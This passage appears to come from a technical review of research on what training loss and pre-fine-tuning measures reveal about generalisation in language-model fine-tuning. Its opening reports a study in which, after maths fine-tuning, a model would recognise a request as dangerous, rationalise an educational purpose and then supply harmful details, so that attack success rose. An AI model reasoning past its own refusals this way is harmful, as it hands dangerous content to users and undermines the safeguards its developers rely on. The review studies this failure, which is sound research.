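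Before training, the model often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, it would note that a request was dangerous, reason that the answer could serve an educational purpose, and then give the details. Ren and colleagues counted such phrases automatically. Across the checkpoints of the long-trace run, the frequency of these phrases correlated at 0.98 with the attack success rate. Many things change steadily during a training run, so this correlation is weak evidence of causation. In the run on short solutions, phrase frequency and attack success showed no such relationship.

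Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and that it treated its own tendency to refuse as another obstacle. Whatever the cause, the training loss could not have revealed the problem, because it measured how well the model predicted maths solutions, and none of those solutions contained a harmful request.

### Incorrect solutions that helped

Solutions with wrong final answers can still be good training data. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeated training helped about equally with correct and incorrect solutions. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, found that incorrect ones could be better. They collected reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B and divided them by whether the final answer was correct. They then trained five models on each kind separately, using equal numbers of traces, and also on a mixture of both.

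The table shows the results of training on maths traces. The general score averages MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | Maths, correct traces | Maths, incorrect traces | General, correct traces | General, incorrect traces | General, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 52.4% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
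| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

In maths itself, neither correct nor incorrect traces were consistently better. On the general tests, every model scored 10 to 15 points higher after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. When Tian and colleagues trained on traces for MMLU questions instead, the out-of-domain advantage of incorrect traces shrank to about 2 points in maths and disappeared for the two largest models.

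The models also fitted the incorrect traces more slowly. With correct traces, the loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, a typical sign of memorisation. With incorrect traces, it declined more smoothly but ended at a comparable level. Tian and colleagues argue that incorrect traces are more varied, so the model can't fit them with a few shortcuts and has to learn reasoning that applies more widely.

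Their evidence for the link between slow fitting and wider improvement is rather weak. The epoch-by-epoch losses they tabulate come from the MMLU runs, where incorrect traces had only a small advantage. From the first epoch to the fifth, the loss on correct traces fell by only 0.04 to 0.06 more than the loss on incorrect ones. Training on the mixture, which contained plenty of correct traces, also worked about as well on the general tests as training on incorrect traces alone. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that fitting correct traces does harm. Perhaps the incorrect traces helped more because they came from harder problems, as Kopiczko and colleagues' wrong solutions probably did, or because they showed more persistent searching.

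Many of the "incorrect" maths traces may not have contained bad reasoning. Tian and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths traces in a category called "Evaluation System", which, judging by its name, is for problems with the marking or the reference answer. It put 2,024 of the 8,697 MMLU traces, where the benefit was smaller, in the same category.

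Their own training method also counts against the idea that slow fitting is good in itself. The method, called GLOW, compares each example's loss with its loss one epoch earlier. It then gives example $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \alpha\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_i)\big),$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the fall in the loss, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The examples that have improved least therefore get the most weight, which pushes the model to fit them sooner. With Qwen2.5-7B and the mixed maths traces, this raised average maths accuracy from 52.7% to 55.2% and the general average from 65.6% to 67.3%.

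GLOW would probably be a poor choice for Gekhman and colleagues' data, because the examples a model learns most slowly there are the unknown facts. An example that is slow to fit is difficult for the model, but learning it may not help.

### Learning rate and batch size

Even when the training answers are good, the run with the lowest training loss isn't always the best. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on large collections of instructions. They found that runs with higher training loss and smaller early gradients tended to finish with better scores. (The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes as the parameters change.) They recommend watching both early on and stopping unpromising runs.

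The clearest case is a comparison of learning rates on Granite-7B, an IBM model. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Learning rate | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 6.76 | 52% | 38% |
| 4e-5 | 6.64 | 52% | 36% |
| 8e-5 | 6.53 | 52% | 37% |
| 1e-4 | 6.47 | 52% | 30% |

The lowest rate had the highest training loss throughout and the best MT-Bench score. MMLU scores didn't change, and GSM8K scores fell clearly only at the highest rate. Each row is a single run, so the small differences could be noise, but the steady decline on MT-Bench is more convincing.

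Increasing the batch size from 128 to 3,840 examples also raised Granite-7B's MT-Bench score from 6.41 to 6.77 and its MMLU score from 51.6% to 52.6%. Larger batches almost automatically produce smaller gradients, because averaging over more examples cancels more of the noise. The small-batch run also made many more updates, reaching its best MMLU score after about 16,400, compared with about 960 for the large-batch run at the same learning rate. Pareja and colleagues suggest that large batches and low learning rates keep the model closer to its pretrained state, so it forgets less.

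High training loss is therefore a side effect of limiting how much training changes the model, and it stops being a good sign when the model barely changes. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 after one pass at the lower learning rate, 1e-5, compared with 44.3% after one pass at 5e-5. A second pass at the lower rate raised the score to 39.0%, still below a single pass at the higher rate.

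O'Neill and colleagues linked lower loss to higher scores, but they used held-out loss and tested the models on the task they were trained for. Pareja and colleagues used training loss and broad benchmarks. The two results seem to conflict, but both could hold if aggressive training teaches the target task well but damages other abilities.

### Uneven fit within a training set

Two models with the same average loss can fit different training examples. In Gekhman and colleagues' mixture, one model could reach 50% training accuracy by learning all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, while another could reach it by learning half of each. By their regression, the first model would score about 4 points higher on the test.

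In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) developed a way to control the fit on individual examples. An engineer sets a threshold, such as a minimum probability of refusing a harmful request. Their method gives each example its own penalty weight, which increases as long as the model misses the threshold on that example. Earlier methods used a single weight for all the examples and required the model to meet the threshold on average. Hounie and colleagues applied these thresholds to refusals, tool choice and search ranking, but not to the ordinary SFT loss.

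The next table shows the average loss on the constraint over the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | One fixed penalty | Requirement on average | Requirement on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Choosing tools | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, tightening the requirement on average performance didn't fix the worst cases, because the model could meet it by improving on easy examples while still failing badly on hard ones.

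A more even fit did not always raise accuracy. In the tool-choice task, a small Llama model had to decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it lacked the right tool. Training with a requirement on each example gave about the same overall accuracy as SimPO, a standard preference-training method, but the two models made different mistakes. With a requirement only on the average across examples, the model got better at recognising requests it couldn't answer and worse at asking follow-up questions.

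The benefit was clearer for safety. With a requirement on each example, a 7-billion-parameter model refused every unsafe test prompt, and its win rate on harmless instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with average requirements or the other methods lowered the win rate by 9%.

Forcing a model to fit every example is risky if some are wrong. A mislabelled example would keep missing its threshold, so its weight would keep growing. Hounie and colleagues therefore also tested a softer version that lets individual examples miss the threshold, with a penalty that rises with the square of the shortfall. This limits the influence of outliers, but it penalises mislabelled and difficult examples in the same way.

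## What the base model contributes

Two fine-tuned models can fit the same examples equally well but perform differently on new problems because they started from different base models. The easiest property of a base model to measure is its prior, the probability it assigns to the training answers before fine-tuning. The prior helps predict which data will be useful, but it is a poor guide to choosing a base model.

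### Likelihood before fine-tuning

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on ten English datasets covering chat, code, maths and older language-processing tasks. They varied the training method, the number of examples and other settings, producing 1,070 fine-tuned models. For the main comparison, they took 1,000 examples from each dataset and tested ten of the base models on twelve benchmarks.

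Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger improvements. This held for many of the models and benchmarks, but not all. Perplexity predicted improvement better than did the average length of the examples or the similarity in subject matter between the dataset and the benchmark.

Each base model was fine-tuned on only ten datasets, so the evidence is weaker than it might seem from the number of models. Three of the ten came from FLAN, a collection of older question-answering and reading tests, and training on FLAN lowered scores on most benchmarks. If FLAN's examples also had high perplexity, those three datasets alone could account for much of the correlation. Alpaca and UltraChat, two sets of chat answers written by OpenAI's models, generally raised scores. Language models usually find text from other language models easy to predict, so low perplexity may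 partly reflect that style.

The relationship also cannot hold at the extreme. If a base model already gave every training token a probability of 1, the dataset would have the lowest possible perplexity, but training with NLL would not change the model.

Training loss can fall steeply just because the data were unfamiliar to the base model. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for forecasting fine-tuning results before training, uses the average and spread of the base model's token losses. According to the paper, datasets with high perplexity typically give faster early improvement in loss but less stable training.

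### Choosing a dataset and choosing a model

Perplexity did much worse when Zeng, Hui and colleagues used it to choose between base models in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025). They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining on 100 billion tokens with different objectives, text mixtures and filters. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task and checked, for all 1,225 pairs of variants, whether a measurement taken before fine-tuning correctly predicted which one would score higher afterwards.

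| Measured before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling gaps in text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy on retrieval questions, with five examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Choosing the variant with the lower perplexity was right less than half the time, so choosing the one with the *higher* perplexity would have worked better. The pretraining objectives probably explain much of this reversal. Some variants were trained to predict the next token, while others were trained to restore passages cut out of the text. Next-token training directly lowers ordinary perplexity, but earlier research had found that gap-filling helps with later fine-tuning. Comparing the variants by perplexity therefore favours those trained on next-token prediction, just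 as comparing models by NLL favours one trained with NLL over one trained with minus p.

These results don't conflict with those of Harada and colleagues. Suppose two base models have the following perplexities on two datasets.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model X | 3 | 6 |
| Base model Y | 4 | 8 |

Harada and colleagues' finding applies to choosing a dataset for a given model, and suggests that dataset A will help both models more than dataset B. Zeng and colleagues' finding applies to choosing between models, and is a reason not to prefer X for its lower perplexities. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, a large general collection of text, rather than on the fine-tuning data.

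The two studies also measured success differently. Harada and colleagues measured improvement over the base model, whereas Zeng and colleagues compared final scores. A strong base model can have little room to improve and still end with a higher score than a weaker one.

Perplexity is more useful for comparing models that differ in size. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, larger models reached lower held-out loss on every dataset, and Qwen and Llama models of similar size reached similar losses. Zeng and colleagues also accept that perplexity tracks fine-tuning results as models grow. They focus on models of equal size with different pretraining, for which even a classifier that combined five measurements ranked only 73 to 75% of pairs correctly. The classifier was right about 90% of the time when the final scores were far apart, but close to guessing when they were similar.

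### When more pretraining hurts

Even within one pretraining run, the checkpoint with the best scores before fine-tuning may not be the best one to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a small open model. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and 2% lower on a set of school science questions. Its performance was about the same as that of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

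The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the result. However, the learning rate also falls during pretraining, so the earlier checkpoints came from a different stage of the schedule. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, giving each a complete schedule. Longer pretraining still led to worse results after fine-tuning on several datasets.

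The proposed explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model's parameters more fragile. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its fragility grows, but later the extra damage from fine-tuning can outweigh the improvement from more pretraining.

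They also analysed a simple linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, largest first. If the network has width $d$ and the noise has scale $\gamma$, learning one more feature of size $\sigma$ changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma.$$

The $-\sigma^2$ in this product is the reduction in loss from learning the feature, and the $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ is the extra loss that noise can cause through it. With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the threshold $2d\gamma^2$ is 2, so learning a feature of size 1 would raise the noisy network's loss by at least 1, although it lowers the loss when there is no noise.

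A lower learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage but can leave the new task only partly learned. More pretraining therefore helps only if the best learning rate for fine-tuning falls quickly enough as pretraining continues.

Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence that larger models are immune, because OLMo-7B had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. If the threshold depends on tokens per parameter, which is a guess, some widely used models may not be far from it.

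### Flatter pretraining solutions

Fragility depends on the shape of the loss surface around the finished base model. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. (The slope also matters in general, but it is small after long pretraining.) For the same movement, five times the curvature means five times the increase in loss.

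In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues tried to reduce this curvature during pretraining by using sharpness-aware minimisation. This method moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the training update from there. It favours solutions where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly.

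Two 60-million-parameter models, one with standard pretraining and one with sharpness-aware pretraining, were fine-tuned on code until both reached the same held-out loss on it. Fine-tuning raised the standard model's pretraining loss by 0.5 and the sharpness-aware model's by 0.1. The advantage remained when the base models compared had equal pretraining loss, so it did not come from stopping pretraining earlier. Keeping the learning rate high for most of pretraining and lowering it only near the end also reduced forgetting, even when it left the base model with a slightly higher pretraining loss.

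The largest of these models had 150 million parameters. Watts and colleagues also used loss to measure both learning and forgetting, so it is still uncertain how much accuracy their method would preserve.

Flatness after fine-tuning appears to be less informative. O'Neill and colleagues found that, among fine-tuned models with the same held-out loss, flatness did not reliably improve predictions of the score on the trained task. This is compatible with the findings of Watts and colleagues, who studied how flatness before fine-tuning affects old abilities. Another of O'Neill and colleagues' experiments fits Watts and colleagues' account. Muon, an alternative to the usual AdamW optimiser, reached flatter solutions on all four datasets, and the models trained with it did about as well on the trained tasks but kept more of their general ability to follow instructions.

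### The same recipe with 278 random seeds

Base models with similar losses can respond differently to fine-tuning, and differences in objective, amount of pretraining and optimiser may not fully explain why. Yang and Park (2026) removed those differences in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* by pretraining 278 small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data.

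The pretraining text described an artificial world of 5,175 cities. Each city had a position on a map, but the text identified cities only by number and never gave their coordinates. It gave facts such as the distance between two cities, so a model had to infer something about their positions to predict the text well.

Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state, to within 10 degrees, the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. The cities in each training problem were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The out-of-domain test mixed cities from both groups.

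The 278 models had final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, but their out-of-domain accuracy ranged from 0.07, near the 0.06 or so expected from guessing, to 0.50. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as real generalisation, because models whose pretraining text had never connected the two groups could score up to 0.20. Of the 278 models, 216 did not meet this threshold, and only 15 reached 0.30.

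Models with lower pretraining loss tended to generalise better, but the correlation was weak ($r=-0.41$) and could not be used to pick out the best models. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, two were among the top 15, about as many as a random choice would give. The researchers also fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with almost exactly the same held-out loss, and accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

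Accuracy on new problems of the trained kind, where all the cities came from one group, was not much more informative. The median model answered 89% of them correctly. Across all 278 models, in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy had a correlation of 0.51. Models with low in-domain accuracy therefore tended to generalise poorly, but many models that never generalised did as well in-domain as those that generalised.

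The pretraining seed affected out-of-domain accuracy more than the fine-tuning seed did. In a random sample of 43 base models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation. The better base models' advantage didn't come from their initial parameters or data order alone. Yang and Park took ten seeds and combined the initial parameters of each with the data orders of the others. The best original model's initial parameters gave an average accuracy of only 0.15 with the other nine data orders.

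### Supplying and copying representations

Yang and Park suspected that the models differed in their representations of the cities, meaning the internal activations a model computes when it reads a city's number. They tested this by changing the representations directly.

A separate version of the setup added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations, through a learned conversion, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Out-of-domain accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Giving each city the coordinates of some other city left it at 0.17, so the benefit came from correct geometry, not from a distinctive signal for each city. In-domain accuracy was a poor indicator of this difference, at 0.93 without coordinates, 0.87 with wrong ones and 0.97 with true ones.

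This experiment shows what a model could do with an ideal map, but not that it can build one. The models relied on the supplied coordinates, and accuracy fell to chance or below when the researchers removed them at test time.

In a more realistic test, Yang and Park copied what a good model (the teacher) had learned into a poor one (the recipient). They continued the recipient's pretraining with an extra loss that pulled its activations in the fifth of six layers towards the teacher's, and kept this loss during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same recipients to copy the teacher's behaviour, meaning its next-token probabilities on the pretraining text. The table shows out-of-domain accuracy for two poor models and for one whose pretraining text had never connected the two groups of cities.

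| | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 | Model with unconnected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Copying the teacher's behaviour | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Copying behaviour made the recipients' predictions more like the teacher's, and the KL divergence between them fell by more than half in every case. But it did not help with the new task, even when the researchers made the copying loss five times stronger for the two poor models. Because the prior is a set of output probabilities, this result means that it does not capture everything a base model contributes. Two models can make similar predictions, and so have similar losses, using representations that are not equally useful for learning something else.

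A representation can be hard to repair after pretraining. Yang and Park took pretrained models with unconnected groups, trained them on the missing relations, and then fine-tuned them on the angle task. None of the 25 runs generalised. Models did generalise when they were given a copy of the representation from a model that had seen both groups together, even though the fine-tuning problems still never mixed the groups.

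Copying the representation did not fix the poor models permanently, however. When the researchers dropped the copying loss during fine-tuning, the first poor model peaked at 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, while the second reached only 0.10. Even when they kept the loss, both models stayed far below the 0.90 that true coordinates made possible.

### Limiting changes to the representation

Models that generalised poorly may have lacked a useful representation, yet they learned the in-domain task well. Yang and Park argue that ordinary fine-tuning lets a model reshape its representation until it fits the training problems, whether or not the new representation works elsewhere. In support of this, models whose parameters changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse ($r=-0.40$).

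They then fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty on such changes:

$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\,\lVert h(x)-h_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's fifth-layer activation and $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the activation of a saved copy of the same model. The researchers replaced the copy at regular intervals, so the representation could still change, but only slowly.

Under this limit, many models could no longer learn the task. In-domain accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with out-of-domain accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The 95% interval for the increase was 0.08 to 0.24, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. In-domain accuracy explained about 45% of the variation in generalisation, up from 26%. In about 95% of pairings of a model that generalised with one that didn't, the model that generalised had the higher in-domain accuracy.

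In-domain success is therefore more informative about a model when the model has to achieve it with its existing representation. The limit on changing the representation needs careful tuning, though. When Yang and Park used a strong penalty to hold two good models to their original representations, the models' accuracy fell. The more flexible version raised their final scores from 0.25–0.27 to 0.31–0.35.

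Harada and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since larger changes to the parameters of their models' middle layers went with larger improvements on benchmarks. But they compared different datasets, and a dataset that teaches a model very little will also change it very little, whereas Yang and Park compared models learning the same task. A large change can mean that a model has learned a lot, or that it had to overwrite something useful to fit the examples.

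### A test on small language models

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on Pythia, a family of open language models for which researchers have released ten versions with different random seeds. They used the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The fine-tuning text stated which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included questions about which country they lived in. They tested the model on that question for the other 160 people, so it had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

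With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the ten larger ones. Copying a strong model's representation into the worst 160-million-parameter model raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. Limiting changes to the weak model's own representation in the same layer raised accuracy only to 0.26, so most of the gain came from the strong model's representation.

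In the larger models, copying from the deep layers raised one recipient's score from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another's from 0.37 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Copying from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model added little beyond limiting change. Copying the teacher's behaviour failed again. The recipients agreed with the teacher on 92 to 96% of next tokens, but their test accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

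One of the two larger teachers scored only 0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the weakest recipient. Yang and Park chose it because it had scored far better when they limited changes to its representation. A model with a good representation can apparently still score poorly after ordinary fine-tuning, so a poor score doesn't prove that the base model was a bad choice.

These experiments confirm that copying can work in language models, but they don't show how much the random seed matters at larger scales. Even the larger Pythia model is tiny by current standards, and the facts are artificial. In the city world, most of the models failed the out-of-domain test completely. The task may be close to the limit of what such small models can learn, and chance differences could matter more than usual near that limit.

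It is also unclear what makes a representation good. Yang and Park tried several summaries of its geometry before fine-tuning, including how accurately a simple formula could recover the cities' coordinates. None had a correlation with later generalisation above 0.16 in absolute value. A better predictor was how well a similar formula could recover the answer to the new task from the base model's activations. Its correlation with generalisation was 0.32 under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.64 when they limited changes to the representation. Even this measure missed more than half of the best models.

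### Knowledge that is easy to read out

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a much stronger link in full-sized language models. To find out which of a model's existing facts can support new learning, they tested eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, such as the continent a place belongs to.

For each relation, they replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so "Europe" might become "crab" and "Asia" might become "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on some of the resulting pairs, such as Paris and crab, within a fictional story. The training text did not include the rule behind the pairs. If the model then answered "crab" for Munich, it must have used information about the two cities that it had learned before fine-tuning.

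Every model learned its training pairs perfectly, so training accuracy could not explain why some relations generalised and others did not. Mehri and Schütze compared two measurements taken before fine-tuning. Recall was how often the base model gave the right original answer, such as "Europe". Linear readability was how well a classifier that uses only weighted sums could predict the original answer from the model's activations for each place, reduced to 16 numbers. They scored the classifier on places it had not trained on.

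The table shows how each measurement correlated with accuracy on untrained pairs. Each range covers the eleven models.

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Linear readability, after controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall, after controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A model can therefore recall a fact without being able to build on it. Linear readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training pairs and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus. In one model, replacing the animal names with words from 13 other categories barely changed the result.

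The mistakes followed the same pattern. If a fine-tuned model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether the classifier had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The classifier's top three answers included 21.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. For the base model's own top three, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

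The high correlations are partly to be expected because the classifier and the fine-tuned model do overlapping tasks. Both have to sort the same subjects into the same groups, starting from the same base model's knowledge. Mehri and Schütze did not alter any representations, so their evidence for a causal link is weaker than Yang and Park's. They also compared relations within each model, so their results don't show that linear readability could be used to pick the better of two base models.

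## Measurements that predict better than training loss

Linear readability helps predict which facts a model can build on. Engineers more often have to choose between fine-tuned versions of a model or decide whether a run is worth finishing, and several other measurements can help with those decisions.

| Measurement | What it needs | When it is available | What researchers predicted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
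| Accuracy before memorisation | Training problems with checkable answers, and test scores from one to three earlier runs | At each checkpoint | Accuracy on new problems of the same kind |
| Held-out loss | Example answers kept out of training | Throughout training | Accuracy after later reinforcement learning |
| Pass@64 | Problems with checkable answers, and at least 64 attempts at each | After SFT | Accuracy after later reinforcement learning |
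| Forecast from a short trial | Hundreds of finished runs, and 100 steps of the new one | Before the full run | Scores on knowledge tests |
| Training loss | Nothing extra | Throughout training | Judged quality of clinical notes |

### Accuracy before memorisation

A model that has memorised its training solutions gets nearly every training problem right, whether or not it can solve new ones. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, therefore measured how well a model solved each training problem before it could reproduce the given solution. The calculation has five steps:

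1. After each epoch, sample several solutions to every training problem and record the share with the right final answer.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the given solution. If it is at or below a threshold $p$, count the problem as memorised and replace its accuracy with zero.
3. For each problem, take the highest of these values over all epochs so far.
4. If the model's current accuracy on the problem is lower than that, use the current accuracy instead.
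5. Average over all the problems.

For one problem at epoch $m$, with accuracy $A$ and perplexity PPL, this gives

$$\min\Big\{\max_{m'\le m} A_{m'}\,\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{PPL}_{m'}>p],\; A_m\Big\}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 1.2 and the model's perplexity on each of two solutions is 1.9, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.02 over four epochs. Its accuracy is 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 on one problem and 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0 on the other. Only the first two epochs count, because perplexity is below the threshold after that. The problems therefore score 0.6 and 0.1, for an average of 0.35, although the model answers both correctly every time by the last epoch.

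Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K and MATH in 52 runs, with peak learning rates from 5e-7 to 5e-4. For Llama, the measure explained 94% of the variation in test accuracy on GSM8K and 95% on MATH. For Gemma, it explained 97% and 88%. Its value was also close to the test accuracy itself, so it could estimate accuracy as well as rank models. On GSM8K with Llama, its correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.98. Three older measures, including how far the weights had moved, had correlations of at most 0.72 in absolute value.

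These figures partly reflect tuning, because the researchers chose $p$ to best match test accuracy. But a threshold chosen on one to three runs also worked on the remaining runs, provided the runs used to choose it differed enough in test accuracy and memorisation.

The measure can't fall unless training accuracy falls, because step 3 keeps the best earlier value. It would therefore miss a late decline in performance like the one Gekhman and colleagues found when a model memorised unknown facts. It also predicts accuracy only on problems like those in the training set, and an engineer who can spare some of these problems can hold them out and test the model directly.

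Accuracy before memorisation is more useful for finding weak spots in the training data. When the researchers started the model's answer with a harmless phrase such as "We know that", accuracy on memorised problems dropped, most of all on those where accuracy before memorisation had been low. They then used GPT to write new versions of the problems that scored below 0.75 on this measure. On GSM8K, this took half as much data as adding random examples to reach the same test accuracy.

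### Choosing a model for reinforcement learning

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, and they usually start from the SFT model with the highest score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025, later at ICLR 2026), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested whether that model is also the best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours, and averaged accuracy over seven maths benchmarks.

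The table shows rank correlations between each measurement's predictions and the actual accuracy after reinforcement learning. In the first two rows, the SFT runs differed in the number of examples and passes. In the last two, they differed in which examples the researchers selected, such as the shortest, the longest or a random sample.

| What varied | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
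|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and passes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Selection of examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | not used | 0.94 |
| Selection of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | not used | 0.98 |

Accuracy after SFT was a fair predictor, but the other two measurements were better. Although the study covers hundreds of models, each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. The correlations also exclude Qwen3-4B because its final accuracy hardly depended on the SFT data. Some of its SFT versions ended with lower accuracy than the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

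In one counterexample, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 5% lower on MATH-500 after SFT on varied, unrepeated examples than after SFT on repeated ones. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on unrepeated examples scored 5.94% higher than the other. With Mistral, SFT accuracy kept improving for up to four passes over the same data, but the result after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Still, in most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

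Training on the shortest examples also raised SFT scores quickly but led to worse final results. The researchers think these examples are easy to learn and teach less reasoning. The early scores may also have been high because the tests allowed only about 8,000 tokens, which favours a model that writes short answers.

Held-out loss helps here because reinforcement learning depends on variety in the model's answers. The method in this study, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all wrong or all right, the model learns nothing from that problem. Repeated SFT can reduce this variety, and a rising held-out loss can be a sign of that reduction.

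The same rise can mislead someone who plans to use the SFT model as it is. In the agent experiments of *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 points. Held-out loss is also unsuitable for comparing SFT datasets that each have their own held-out examples, because some answers are harder to predict than others. The last two rows of the table therefore have no figure for it.

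Pass@64 avoids this problem because every model attempts the same test problems, but estimating it takes a lot of compute. *Quagmires* used 256 sampled answers per problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that base models with higher pass@k generally have higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

### A test on code

Pass@64 can also fail to distinguish models that later turn out very different. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to five SFT checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. All five had a pass@64 between 89.7% and 93.2% before the reinforcement learning.

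| SFT passes | Pass@1 before | Best pass@10 during reinforcement learning | Pass@10 afterwards, fuller test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst starting point on both measures. The entropy of the model's first predicted token was a better warning sign. It fell from 0.227 to 0.120 between the first and last checkpoints, and its rank correlation with the best pass@10 was 0.69, compared with −0.75 for pass@1.

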